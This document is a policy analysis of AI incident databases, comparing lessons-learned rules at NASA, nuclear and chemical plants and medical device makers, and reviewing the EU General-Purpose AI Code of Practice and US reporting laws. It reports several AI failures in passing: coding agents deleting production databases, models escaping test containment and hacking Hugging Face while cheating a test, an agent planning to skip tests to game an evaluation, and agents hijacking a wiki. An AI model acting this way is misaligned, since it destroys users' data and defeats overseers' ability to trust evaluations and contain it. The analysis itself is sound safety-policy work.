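| Cause | The test address led to the live database | Deliberate misuse |
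| Fix | OpenAI said it was adding safeguards | No known developer to make one |

An engineer could use the first entry to build a test in an afternoon. She would set up a project whose test address leads to a simulated live database, ask the model for test data, and see whether it checks where the address leads before deleting anything. She still wouldn't know how often GPT-5.6 Sol handled the same situation safely, or what its reasoning was in this case. People could also reasonably blame whoever put the wrong address in the settings, but she doesn't need to settle who was at fault to want a model that checks the address.

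She would learn only that scammers impersonate executives on video calls from the second entry. That might lead her to add fraud to a list of risks, if it wasn't there already. She wouldn't learn whether a frontier model had played any part, or whether a refusal would have stopped the scam.

Most entries are less vague than the second about who was responsible. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and found that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4%. Deepfakes accounted for 80% of those. However, a developer can't build a test from a company's name alone.

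An engineer may also find different causes for the same incident in different databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used an access key with very wide permissions to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and doesn't mention the key. Both explanations may be right, but the first suggests restricting access keys and the second testing how well the model understands its task.

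### Missing fields and missing explanations

Part of the problem is how the databases are organised. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and found that neither had a field for the AI system's version or the incident's severity or cause. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that the two databases had only six fields in common, which makes them hard to combine.

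Incident 1672 in the AI Incident Database has no separate field for the cause, but an editor explained it in the description. A reader who finds the entry can learn the cause, but someone looking for every incident involving a misdirected database address would have to search the text and could miss entries that editors worded differently. The database now has a field for the AI systems involved, though in this entry it mixes exact names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with broad types such as "Large language models".

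The database also hosts several optional classification schemes. One covers technical causes and marks each as "known" or "potential", a sensible way to deal with thin evidence. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

Broad categories can also hide the details engineers need to design tests. Ezell and colleagues use an example from Paeth and colleagues, in which two self-driving cars of the same model crash. One failed to handle unexpected braking, and the other misidentified a stop sign. A database could classify both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, although an engineer would need a very different test for each.

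The hardest information to find is what fixed the problem, since usually only the developer knows. Editors of the AI Incident Database try to collect companies' responses, and had tagged 163 reports as responses by March 2025. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these didn't meet the database's definition, which requires an official response from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. Many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other people. In the few that qualified, companies said they intended to improve but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

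### Documented risks and recorded harms

A record with no technical detail can still show a developer that a kind of harm happens, which is most useful if developers tend to overlook that harm. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues tried to measure what developers overlook by comparing the risks developers describe with the harms in the AI Incident Database.

They collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face, in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the blank template. The cards with real content mentioned risks 37,401 times, counting repeats. The researchers then used the language model GPT-4o to sort these mentions and 869 incidents into the same seven categories. The five largest gaps or overlaps were:

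| Category | Share of risks developers mentioned | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the AI system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers mostly wrote about what could go wrong inside the model and rarely about what people might do with it, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of recorded harms. Academic and industry researchers came closer to matching the recorded harms. Malicious use made up 17% of the 967 risks in a separate collection drawn from their publications.

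Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot. The finding is weaker evidence about frontier laboratories, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and many people copy another model's risk section. Someone who publishes a small speech-recognition model may also have good reason not to discuss fraud. The incident figures also reflect the database's reporting bias. OpenAI's system cards already cover several kinds of misuse, so its staff would probably learn less from the comparison than a typical Hugging Face user would.

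Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 499 incidents involving generative AI. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them. Failures of the model itself were less common: 56 incidents involved false statements presented as facts, 19 involved prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and 13 involved failed safeguards. Most incidents harmed people who hadn't chosen to use the system.

Li and colleagues concluded that testing a model's capabilities mostly protects its users, and that protecting everyone else also requires studying how people use it. A frontier developer could act on this by checking how many of its tests consider people other than users, even without knowing what caused any of the incidents. But the figures can't show which failures are most common. The researchers suspect that companies under-report the problems they find during design and testing, which are most like the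 problems a pre-release tester looks for.

### Risks without precedent

Frontier developers test for some disasters that have never happened. A critic could therefore argue that even with better entries, the databases would have little to offer on biological weapons or on models that escape human control. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that existing databases covered tangible harms from deployed systems and paid comparatively little attention to catastrophic risks. In Rao and colleagues' data, AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of recorded harms. It would be a serious mistake for a developer to treat that share as a measure of the danger, because a risk can be large before its first incident.

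Old records may also mislead developers about new models. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that most of the harm fell on users and most of it wasn't malicious. Li and colleagues found that most incidents in their own data harmed people who weren't using the system. Malicious use was the most common single failure, though it contributed to fewer than half of the incidents. They think the difference between generative and older AI explains the contrast. Their own study is already dated, because only three of its 499 incidents involved AI-generated code. A developer who relied on it to set priorities in 2025 would have paid little attention to coding agents, which went on to delete databases over the following year.

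Supporters of incident records can reply that a database can include near misses and failures in tests as well as disasters. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records the Hugging Face escape, in which the models were trying to cheat on a test. This incident is much closer to the gravest risks than most database entries. A developer can test for the same behaviour before a worse case occurs.

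That escape became public partly because it affected another company. Failures that stay inside a laboratory are easier to leave out of incident records. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass. The incident harmed nobody, and outsiders know about it because researchers published it. Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that AI still had no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely.

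Patterns across several incidents can also make up for missing detail, as with the data deletions by coding agents. The AI Incident Database's *production database servers* page includes another case, from late July 2026, in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset a live database while working on a migration. In several of these cases, the agent had a routine job and access to a live system. Even without knowing why each earlier model failed, an engineer could give her model a harmless job and access to a simulated live system, and see what it does.

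The same pattern is a reason to worry less about the age of records. The Replit entry was still a good guide to what much newer models did a year later, but an old record of a chatbot failing at simple arithmetic would probably be of little use now. Developers can easily check whether an old record still applies by running the old test on the new model, though a pass doesn't prove that the wider risk has gone.

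Finally, developers also consider harms short of catastrophe before a release. OpenAI, for example, has added tests for destructive actions and emotional reliance. Records of such harms can be useful even when the developer already knows about the failure. According to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), OpenAI had warned of the risk beforehand. Accounts of what users lost could still help its reviewers decide whether the next model's deletion rate is acceptable.

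Richards and colleagues argue that the AI Incident Database is better for studying how people respond to failures than for technical learning. One of their examples is the circulation of AI-generated nude images of students at a New Jersey high school. The public record covers the parents' demands, the school's response, the police investigation and calls for new laws, but it doesn't identify the tool. This information could help the people who decide on a release judge how seriously the public would take a similar failure, but it wouldn't help anyone design a test.

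These replies apply best to failures that have already happened on a small scale. They apply much less to biological weapons, where a developer has to rely on expert knowledge and its own experiments, and where publishing a detailed record of a near miss might itself be dangerous.

### Proposals for richer records

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain the exact model version, a link to the system card, a description of the tools, and logs with private details removed. The developer would keep the full logs, the model's reasoning and a history of changes, and give them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators could also get access to the model to re-run the incident.

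This would supply most of what a test designer needs, but it has practical problems. Logs contain private data and cost money to store. In 2025 Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, with exceptions such as violations of its rules. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for more than ten weeks. If a customer's agent did something similar and nobody noticed for that long, the log might already have been deleted. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match what led to its actions. Other developers would see only the shorter report unless the investigators published their findings.

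Another approach is flaw disclosure, in which someone reports a weakness before it causes harm. EchoLeak has a CVE number, as conventional software flaws often do. The AI Vulnerability Database collects weaknesses in AI systems more generally, but according to Agarwal and Nene it had only about 40 entries when the AI Incident Database had 759 incidents. A good flaw report explains how to trigger the failure, so it can be more useful to a test designer than a news story. It can also help attackers if it is published before the developer has fixed the flaw.

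Kolt and colleagues suggest that frontier developers share test results, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and details of safeguards with one another, governments and independent experts. Developers would receive the information only if they contributed. This directly addresses risks that have no precedent, since a company could report a model's dangerous capability before anyone had used it. But the exchange would be private, and smaller developers with nothing to contribute would be left out.

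The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with a reporting template from the European Commission and a proposal from CSET. The three differ in what they would tell a test designer:

- The OECD asks how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. It also asks whether the AI caused the harm directly or contributed to it, and has categories for overreliance, misuse and human error.
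- The Commission asks for software versions and other details that identify the product. It wants a likely cause at first and leaves the root cause to a final report.
- CSET asks for technical documents such as system cards and model cards.

An engineer would want parts of all three. For the GPT-5.6 Sol deletion, the OECD's questions would distinguish the person's mistake in the settings from the model's failure to check them, and the Commission's would identify the software versions.

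By late 2026, none of these formats had become standard for shared databases. The Commission has published its templates, and some laws require developers to report certain serious incidents, but those reports go to authorities. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still found inconsistent definitions, categories and reporting practices, and proposed their own template. Some of the fullest public records now come from developers. For example, Anthropic's account of Claude's three intrusions during cybersecurity tests described the task, the mistaken internet connection and what each model did, and the company later published the new precautions. Together, these cover most of a test designer's list, but Anthropic decided what to include and when to publish it.

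## What happened where consulting past incidents was required

Even a complete incident database can't help developers who don't consult it, and one remedy is to require them to do so. GAO's auditors wanted a similar rule for military planners, but the Defense Department declined to write one. Other organisations have had such rules for decades. NASA directed its project managers to review past lessons. US regulators require nuclear and chemical plants to take earlier incidents into account, and EU law requires medical device manufacturers to plan how they will collect public information about similar products.

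NASA's rule on consulting past incidents was loose, and the agency rarely checked whether anyone followed it. Many managers ignored the database, and most of those who searched it found nothing they could use. The nuclear industry's rule is much stricter and probably works better, though it has also failed badly at least once.

### NASA's rules

NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in late 1999. The Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the atmosphere because its navigation software used English units where it needed metric ones. The Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its descent engines too early, but investigators couldn't be certain because it couldn't transmit data on its way down. GAO's *NASA* (2002) points out that the agency had already learned how important such data was when its 1992 Mars Observer mission failed. Sending data during the descent wouldn't have saved the lander, but engineers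 would have learned more about how to protect the next one.

NASA's database of past lessons, the Lessons Learned Information System, went online in the mid-1990s and held more than 900 lessons by 2002. GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) quotes the rules of the time, under which managers "should" review and apply past lessons where appropriate and "shall" document and submit significant new ones. In government rules, "shall" normally marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. On that reading, NASA required managers to submit new lessons but only advised them to review past ones. GAO nevertheless described both as requirements, and noted that NASA also directed managers to consult the database before major milestones.

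NASA then changed the rules three times, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA’s Lessons Learned Information System* (2012).

| Rules | Using past lessons | Contributing new lessons |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 2001 | Managers "should" review and apply them where appropriate | Managers "shall" submit significant ones promptly |
| November 2002 | Managers had to apply significant lessons throughout their work, and report at each major milestone how far they had done so | Required at the end of the main phases, and at other times as appropriate |
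| March 2005 | Programme managers had to evaluate lessons from earlier programmes | Required throughout the project |
| March 2007 | Managers had to describe how they would use lessons, but didn't have to use the database | Required only when the project closed |

The 2002 version was the most demanding for people using the lessons, because managers had to account for what they had done with them. Under the 2007 version, managers could comply by describing what the project intended to do.

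### What the managers did

In June and July 2001, GAO sent a questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers, and 60% completed it. Of the respondents, 27% hadn't known about the database before the survey. About 45% said their programme or project had searched it at least once in the previous two years, but only 17.5% had ever applied a lesson from it. 58% said NASA's systems infrequently gave them the right lesson at the right time.

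Managers didn't reliably follow the compulsory part of the rule either. Only 23% said they had submitted a lesson in the previous two years, while 43% said they had not. Some of them may have had nothing significant to report, but making submission compulsory evidently had little effect by itself. One manager warned GAO that "merely making it another requirement" on top of an overwhelming workload would doom the effort.

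The inspector general's auditors later surveyed the managers of 32 science and space flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and got answers from 28 projects. Sixteen managers had used the database and 12 had contributed to it. Six of the 16 users called it useful, and the other ten said it hadn't helped their projects at all. One manager found nothing useful but added that "we were able to say that we had checked this box".

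If NASA had enforced a duty to search, and the 12 managers who never used the database had found it useful as often as the 16 who did, four or five more of the 28 projects would have benefited. The real number would probably have been lower, because some of the 12 avoided the database, expecting to find nothing relevant. Several managers said that their projects were unique, or "vastly different" from the ones in the database.

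The two surveys measured different things, so their results shouldn't be read as a change over time. GAO's 17.5% counts managers who had applied a lesson, while the later auditors' 57% counts managers who had used the database at all. GAO also asked every kind of manager, including those in aeronautics research, but the later auditors asked only about flight projects that had reached launch. GAO's question about searches covered two years. The later question covered a project's whole development, which gave managers more time to have looked at least once.

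The second survey also can't show what effect the 2007 change had, because the auditors didn't separate projects that would have done much of their work under the strict 2002 rules, such as one launched in 2005, from those that would have done much of it under the relaxed rules, such as one launched in 2011. The auditors argued that weaker rules had contributed to the neglect of the database. That is plausible, but some managers never knew the rules. Only ten of the 28 were familiar with the requirement to contribute lessons.

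NASA also improved the software between the surveys. In 2005 it launched an internal network that could search several repositories at once, and Nextgov's *NASA's new mission* (2006) quotes an official saying that people were getting more information, faster. In 2012 managers were still complaining that the database was hard to use.

### Few checks and a small budget

NASA's managers had little reason to expect anyone to check whether they had consulted past lessons. After new rules on the lessons process took effect in March 2005, the agency's Chief Engineer completed only one agency-wide assessment of the process, in 2010. The auditors considered that assessment inadequate, partly because it didn't examine whether the committees responsible for lessons at NASA's centres were encouraging projects to use them. Eight of the ten centres hadn't fully complied with the rules, and four had no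 such committee.

In 2002 the agency also failed to measure how often projects applied a lesson, although it counted visits and searches. Ten years later, when auditors asked whether the database was worth keeping, the Chief Engineer defended it with monthly usage figures.

Running the database cost $782,000 in the 2011 financial year, and the NASA Office of Inspector General doubted that this was a prudent investment. The sum is small by NASA's standards. The Mars Climate Orbiter cost $75 million to develop, enough to run the database for about 95 years at the 2011 rate, ignoring inflation. If the database prevented one such loss in a century, it would nearly pay for itself. But nobody has shown that it has prevented one, and neither survey measured whether it had.

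### What NASA did next

NASA kept the database and appointed a chief knowledge officer to take charge of sharing knowledge across the agency. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group, had recommended the role in January 2012, and NASA (2013) describes the appointment as a response to the panel. A new policy then let each centre and mission directorate choose its own approach.

The panel still wasn't satisfied. It found that critical knowledge from accidents and investigations didn't always get into NASA's standards or into places where staff could easily find it (Hoffman, 2014, *NASA Knowledge Community Briefing*). NASA agreed and promised to write more of this knowledge into standards. It also promised to appoint a "knowledge referee", a group of technical staff who would pick out the lessons that most deserved attention. NASA lists the panel's recommendation as closed, with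 a final response from the panel in February 2015.

Hoffman, then NASA's chief knowledge officer, considered the agency good at recording and sharing lessons but rated it inadequate at helping people discover them. He wanted better search, reminders, and a culture with an "expectation to discover". The 2002 rules had tried to create a similar expectation by making managers report on the lessons they applied.

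NASA later tried to make projects plan their learning in advance. *Developing a Knowledge Management (KM) Plan* (2018) concedes that many projects had gathered lessons at closeout as a "perfunctory check-off activity". NASA then required each project to have a knowledge management plan, and the guidance advises managers to name the people responsible for learning from other projects. It suggests searching the database, talking to other managers and reading case studies early on, but says its examples aren't prescriptive.

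The 2021 rules were less strict for programmes, the larger efforts that individual projects belong to. NASA's *NPR 7120.5* requires safety and risk management plans for programmes but lists the knowledge management plan as a best practice. Project teams were still responsible for looking for relevant lessons during planning and afterwards, according to the host of NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2021).

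According to NASA's *LLIS Data Instructions*, the database now holds about 2,100 documents and remains the agency's main way to collect and share lessons. NASA's *Lessons Learned* says the agency applies lessons by updating processes, checklists, handbooks and formal policy. This saves engineers from searching the database and may be the most useful thing NASA does with its lessons, although in 2012 six of the ten centres weren't linking lessons to their engineering standards. None of these later documents gives new figures on how many managers use the database or what they change as a result.

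### Nuclear plants

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned his colleagues after the first incident, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

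The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in 1980 with a list of new requirements. One required plants to have procedures ensuring that safety information from inside and outside the company was "continually supplied to operators and other personnel" and added to their training. The procedures had to specify who would review the information and how the company would turn recommendations into changes at the plant, and they had to keep unimportant reports from obscuring important ones. This duty was much broader than NASA's because it covered everything from receiving a report to acting on it.

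Two organisations check whether plants consult past incidents. The Commission inspects plants and can penalise them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up in 1979, sends teams to visit and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but they affect the plant's insurance costs, and executives at other companies hear about poor ones. The Institute also analyses incidents and sends plants specific recommendations, so its inspectors can ask what a plant did about a particular recommendation. Many other countries also contribute to shared records. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

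Serious incidents at US plants became much rarer over the following two decades. As in aviation, better equipment and training account for part of the decline. The duty to consult past incidents probably helped too, since many of those improvements depended on knowing what had gone wrong elsewhere.

The inspections didn't always work. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The industry had known for years that this acid could corrode steel, and other plants had found cracks in the same kind of fitting. The Commission's review concluded that the plant, the industry and the Commission had failed to follow up adequately on experience at other plants. Davis-Besse had the information, the procedures and regular inspections,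 but still judged that the problem could wait.

### Chemical plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued rules in 1992 for sites that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. A team must analyse what could go wrong in each process and update the analysis at least every five years. The analysis must address "any previous incident which had a likely potential for catastrophic consequences in the workplace", which includes near misses.

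Because of the phrase "in the workplace", a company could reasonably read the rule as requiring the team to review only incidents at its own site. The Environmental Protection Agency left the phrase out of its parallel rule in 1996, which gives teams following that rule more reason to look at other companies' accidents, but neither rule names a database or specifies how far to search.

OSHA's rule is more precise about what happens after the analysis. The employer must promptly resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so, and tell the affected workers what it plans to do. It must also audit its own compliance every three years. Government inspectors can ask to see all of this, but they rarely visit most sites, and often only after an accident or a complaint.

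The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people, is the best-known case of a site failing to learn from its own record. Fuel overflowed from a vent stack and caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board found eight serious releases from the same stack in the years before. These were clearly workplace incidents, so the refinery didn't need a shared database to find them. OSHA had inspected the site after earlier deaths but hadn't done a thorough planned inspection of how the refinery managed explosion risk.

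The disaster shows that a legal duty to consider past incidents may have little effect when a company is used to a problem and doesn't expect an inspector to ask about it. Because this is only one case, it can't show how well thousands of other sites follow the rule.

### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a device once patients are using it. The plan must cover the collection and use of "publicly available information about similar medical devices", which includes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving competitors' products. Manufacturers must prepare the plan before selling the device, but their duty is mainly to monitor it afterwards.

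Manufacturers search for past incidents before marketing a device mainly as part of the clinical evaluation, in which they gather evidence that the device is safe and works. Under European guidance from 2016, they should write down where they will search, which terms they will use and how they will decide what to include, so that a reviewer could repeat the search. They commonly include the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of adverse events. Like AI incident records, many of its reports are incomplete or unverified, and they can't show how often a device fails.

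For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer can't start selling until an independent certification company, called a notified body, has reviewed its documents and is satisfied. This gives the notified body more power than the nuclear or chemical inspectors have over a plant that is already running. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which might discourage it from asking hard questions.

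Before a release, a frontier developer is in a similar position to a medical device manufacturer. It has a finished or nearly finished product, competitors with comparable products, and a public record of past incidents that varies in quality. But a company making a hip implant can easily list similar implants, which is harder to do for a product with no single purpose. The manufacturer's search also has a narrower purpose, which is to find out whether a type of device has a known problem. The manufacturer still has to test whether its own design shares that problem.

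### Does inspection produce use or paperwork?

At NASA, one manager searched the database mainly to be able to say they had done so, and many projects treated their final lessons as a formality. This gives some support to sceptics who expect a company facing an inspection to produce whatever document the inspector wants to see. But there was hardly any inspection at NASA, so its experience shows that people may comply with a rule only superficially, without showing that inspection makes the problem worse.

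A comparison of two NASA centres gives less support to inspection. The auditors found that only the Glenn Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had fully complied with the rules on processing lessons. From 2008 to 2010, the Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons. Glenn received about $470,000, some of it for agency-wide activities, and contributed five. An inspector who checked only whether each centre had the right committees and procedures would have passed both. Counting lessons isn't ideal either, because it doesn't measure how useful they are.

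Inspectors can learn more than the paperwork shows if they know the subject and ask about particular incidents. A nuclear inspector can pick a recent valve failure at another plant, ask an operator what happened, and then check whether this plant has changed its procedure. Faking that for every incident the inspector might choose would take a lot of effort. But such inspectors are expensive, and an industry with a handful of large companies may struggle to find people who understand the technology and don't work for one of them.

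Ford took a different approach, which GAO described in 2002 as an example for NASA. Every Ford plant had to raise its productivity by 5% a year, and a company database offered methods that had worked at other plants. Managers used the database because it helped them reach the target, and they trusted the entries because experts had checked them. Nobody had to check whether managers had searched it. This approach is harder to copy for safety because, although a plant manager can measure productivity every year, a project can succeed by luck even if it ignores every past failure.

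On balance, the evidence favours inspections that check what changed, not just whether a search took place, but it is far from conclusive. The nuclear industry had stronger inspections than NASA, but it also had more similar plants, better reports and a near-disaster that had frightened everyone involved. Any of these could explain why its operators were more attentive to past incidents.

### Searching and explaining

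A duty to search past incidents requires different work from a duty to explain what came of the search. A project manager can fulfil the first by typing a few words into a database and recording the date. To fulfil the second, she has to say which records were relevant, what she changed because of them, and why she left other things unchanged.

GAO describes two NASA projects that went through all the lessons in the database. One attached the appropriate lessons to its safety plan as an appendix. The other sorted the lessons by technical discipline and gave each group to specialists in that field, who decided whether they applied to the project. Both projects did far more than most, but an appendix can go unread, while the second project gave each lesson to someone who could act on it.

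One official told GAO that reviewing the lessons in the database took about two weeks. If one person did this full time for roughly 900 lessons, each lesson got about five minutes. Spending another ten minutes per lesson to write an explanation would add nearly four weeks, most of it spent on lessons unrelated to the project. A sensible rule would therefore require explanations only for records that a first search identifies as relevant.

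But that gives teams an incentive to find as few relevant records as possible. A team that expects to write a page about each one may choose narrow search terms or decide quickly that an incident doesn't apply. The European guidance on medical devices partly addresses this, because a reviewer who can repeat the search can see what the manufacturer left out. As the NASA Office of Inspector General described them, NASA's 2002 rules had no such safeguard. Managers had to report how far they had applied lessons, so a manager who had found none would have had little to report.

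The fear of lawsuits that discourages companies from publishing their incidents also applies to written explanations. A company might respond by writing vaguely, or by fixing more problems than it otherwise would. Despite this risk, the chemical rules require employers to document how they resolved each recommendation.

A story from NASA's own podcast suggests that asking people to justify a decision can lead them to consult past lessons, even when no rule requires it. Michael Bell, who ran the lessons programme, said a manager asked someone to justify an unusually expensive project. Within half an hour, the person sent her links to lessons about earlier failures and argued that the money was needed to avoid repeating them. Bell had an interest in making his database look useful, and the person was defending a budget they already wanted. A more probing question would have been which past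 failures the project still risked repeating.

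## Rules that ask frontier developers to consult incident records

Among rules for frontier developers, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to the nuclear industry's duty to learn from other plants, though it is less strict. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to take serious incidents and near misses into account when they assess a model, including those that involved similar models from other companies. The Code mentions incident databases only as examples of where to look, so a company can comply without consulting one.

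American law on AI incidents mostly concerns reporting. California and New York require developers to report their own incidents to the state, but don't require them to consult records of anyone else's.

### What the Code asks for

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding EU law. Under the Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those that come from the most powerful capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks.

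A signatory's obligations often depend on a single word. "Will" marks a commitment, and "such as" introduces examples. The glossary defines "including" to mean that the items that follow are the minimum.

| Measure | What signatories commit to | Where incident records come in |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, listing the risks | Take into account relevant information about the model and similar models | Serious incidents and near misses are part of the minimum |
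| 3.1, gathering background information | Search as broadly and deeply as is appropriate for the risk | Incident databases are one of eight example methods |
| 3.2, testing | Use the background information when designing tests | Only if the search covered them |
| 3.4, estimating the risk | Use at least the information gathered so far | Serious incidents tracked under Commitment 9 count |
| 4.1, judging whether the risk is acceptable | Use at least the results of the earlier steps | Indirectly, through those results |
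| 7.3, reporting to the regulator | Describe how they identified risks and what they found | No list of the records consulted |
| 9.1, tracking serious incidents | Review outside sources | Incident databases are an example, as are media reports and research papers |

Measure 2.1 has the strongest wording. The glossary defines a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, based on public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities and tendencies. A signatory therefore can't dismiss a serious incident just because it involved a competitor's model.

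The AI Act defines "serious incident" narrowly. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, a near miss is a situation that could have become one of these. Many entries in the public incident databases wouldn't qualify, though a company that lost its whole production database could argue that this was serious harm to property.

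Measure 3.1 is looser because it lists incident databases as one example method among others, such as web searches, literature reviews and expert interviews, and the list ends with "and/or". A signatory could choose two or three of the other methods and leave out the databases, as long as its search was appropriate for the risk.

Measure 9.1 commits signatories to reviewing outside sources, but mainly so that they notice and report serious incidents involving their own models. A company could reasonably search a database only for the names of its own products.

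Incidents can also reopen an assessment after a release. Under Measure 7.6, signatories update their report on a model if they have reason to think its safety case no longer holds, such as a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model.

### Who has signed, and what the regulator has done

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta hasn't signed any of the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list.

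Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to show in some other way that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and they may receive more requests for information. For signatories, enforcement focuses on whether they follow the Code, and they can withdraw at any time.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions. The Code doesn't require developers to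 consult an incident database, so a fine merely for not doing so seems very unlikely. The Office would have to argue that the developer's whole search for information was inadequate.

It also has few people to make such arguments. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit.

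The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests dealt with security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

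In early November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes from their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

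*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the companies, among other questions, how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents. A good answer would document a changed assessment, but the change would have been prompted by the company's own incident rather than by a shared record.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

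The rules may not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face escape was a research model that it never released. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have questioned this. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

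### Reporting incidents and reading about them

When developers have to report incidents, the regulator learns what went wrong. Other developers benefit only if the regulator shares the information and they read it, and none of the new rules requires both.

The AI Act itself requires only reporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, under which developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The Code adds deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

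OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission on its agents' takeover of the German wiki. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly. The report isn't public, so another developer couldn't have used it to design a test.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially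 greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face escape, so a similar event might not be reportable.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

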